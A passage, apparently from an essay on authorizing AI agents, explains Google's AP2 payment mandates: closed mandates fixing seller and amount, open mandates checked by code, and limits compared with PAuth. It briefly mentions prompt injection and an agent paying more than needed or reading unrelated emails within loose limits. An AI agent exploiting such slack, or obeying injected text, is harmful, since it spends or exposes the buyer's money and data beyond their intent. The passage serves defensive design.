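Payments need less of this guesswork, because software can check the seller and the amount for an exact match. Google's AP2 relies on such checks. Under version 0.2, what the buyer signs depends on whether the buyer is present to see the final purchase.

A buyer who is present can approve a closed mandate, which specifies the seller, the exact amount and the means of payment. G then equals N for the payment. The agent did the searching but has no choice left to make about the money.

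A buyer who will be absent signs an open mandate instead, and ordinary code checks the agent's closed mandate against it. For the Lisbon trip, the open mandate could permit one payment of less than $400 to any of three airlines, from a particular debit card, before Friday evening. The code would accept a payment of $310 to the second airline but reject one of $410, or one of $310 to a fourth airline, even if the fourth airline has the better flight. Nobody has to interpret the buyer's request at payment time, and a prompt injection can't change how the code compares the two mandates.

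Someone first has to translate "under $400" into an amount, a list of sellers and an expiry time. If an agent drafts the mandate, the buyer has to notice any mistakes before signing, as with the revised requests in PAuth. A short form with named fields is probably easier to check than a paragraph, but a valid signature still proves only that the buyer approved the limits, not that they understood them.

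An open mandate also allows any payment within its limits. If the same seat is available for $310 and $390, the agent can pay either price, whereas PAuth could hold it to the cheaper one if the user had asked for it. A payment mandate also restricts only the payment, not which emails the agent reads while looking for the receipt or who else receives the passport number.
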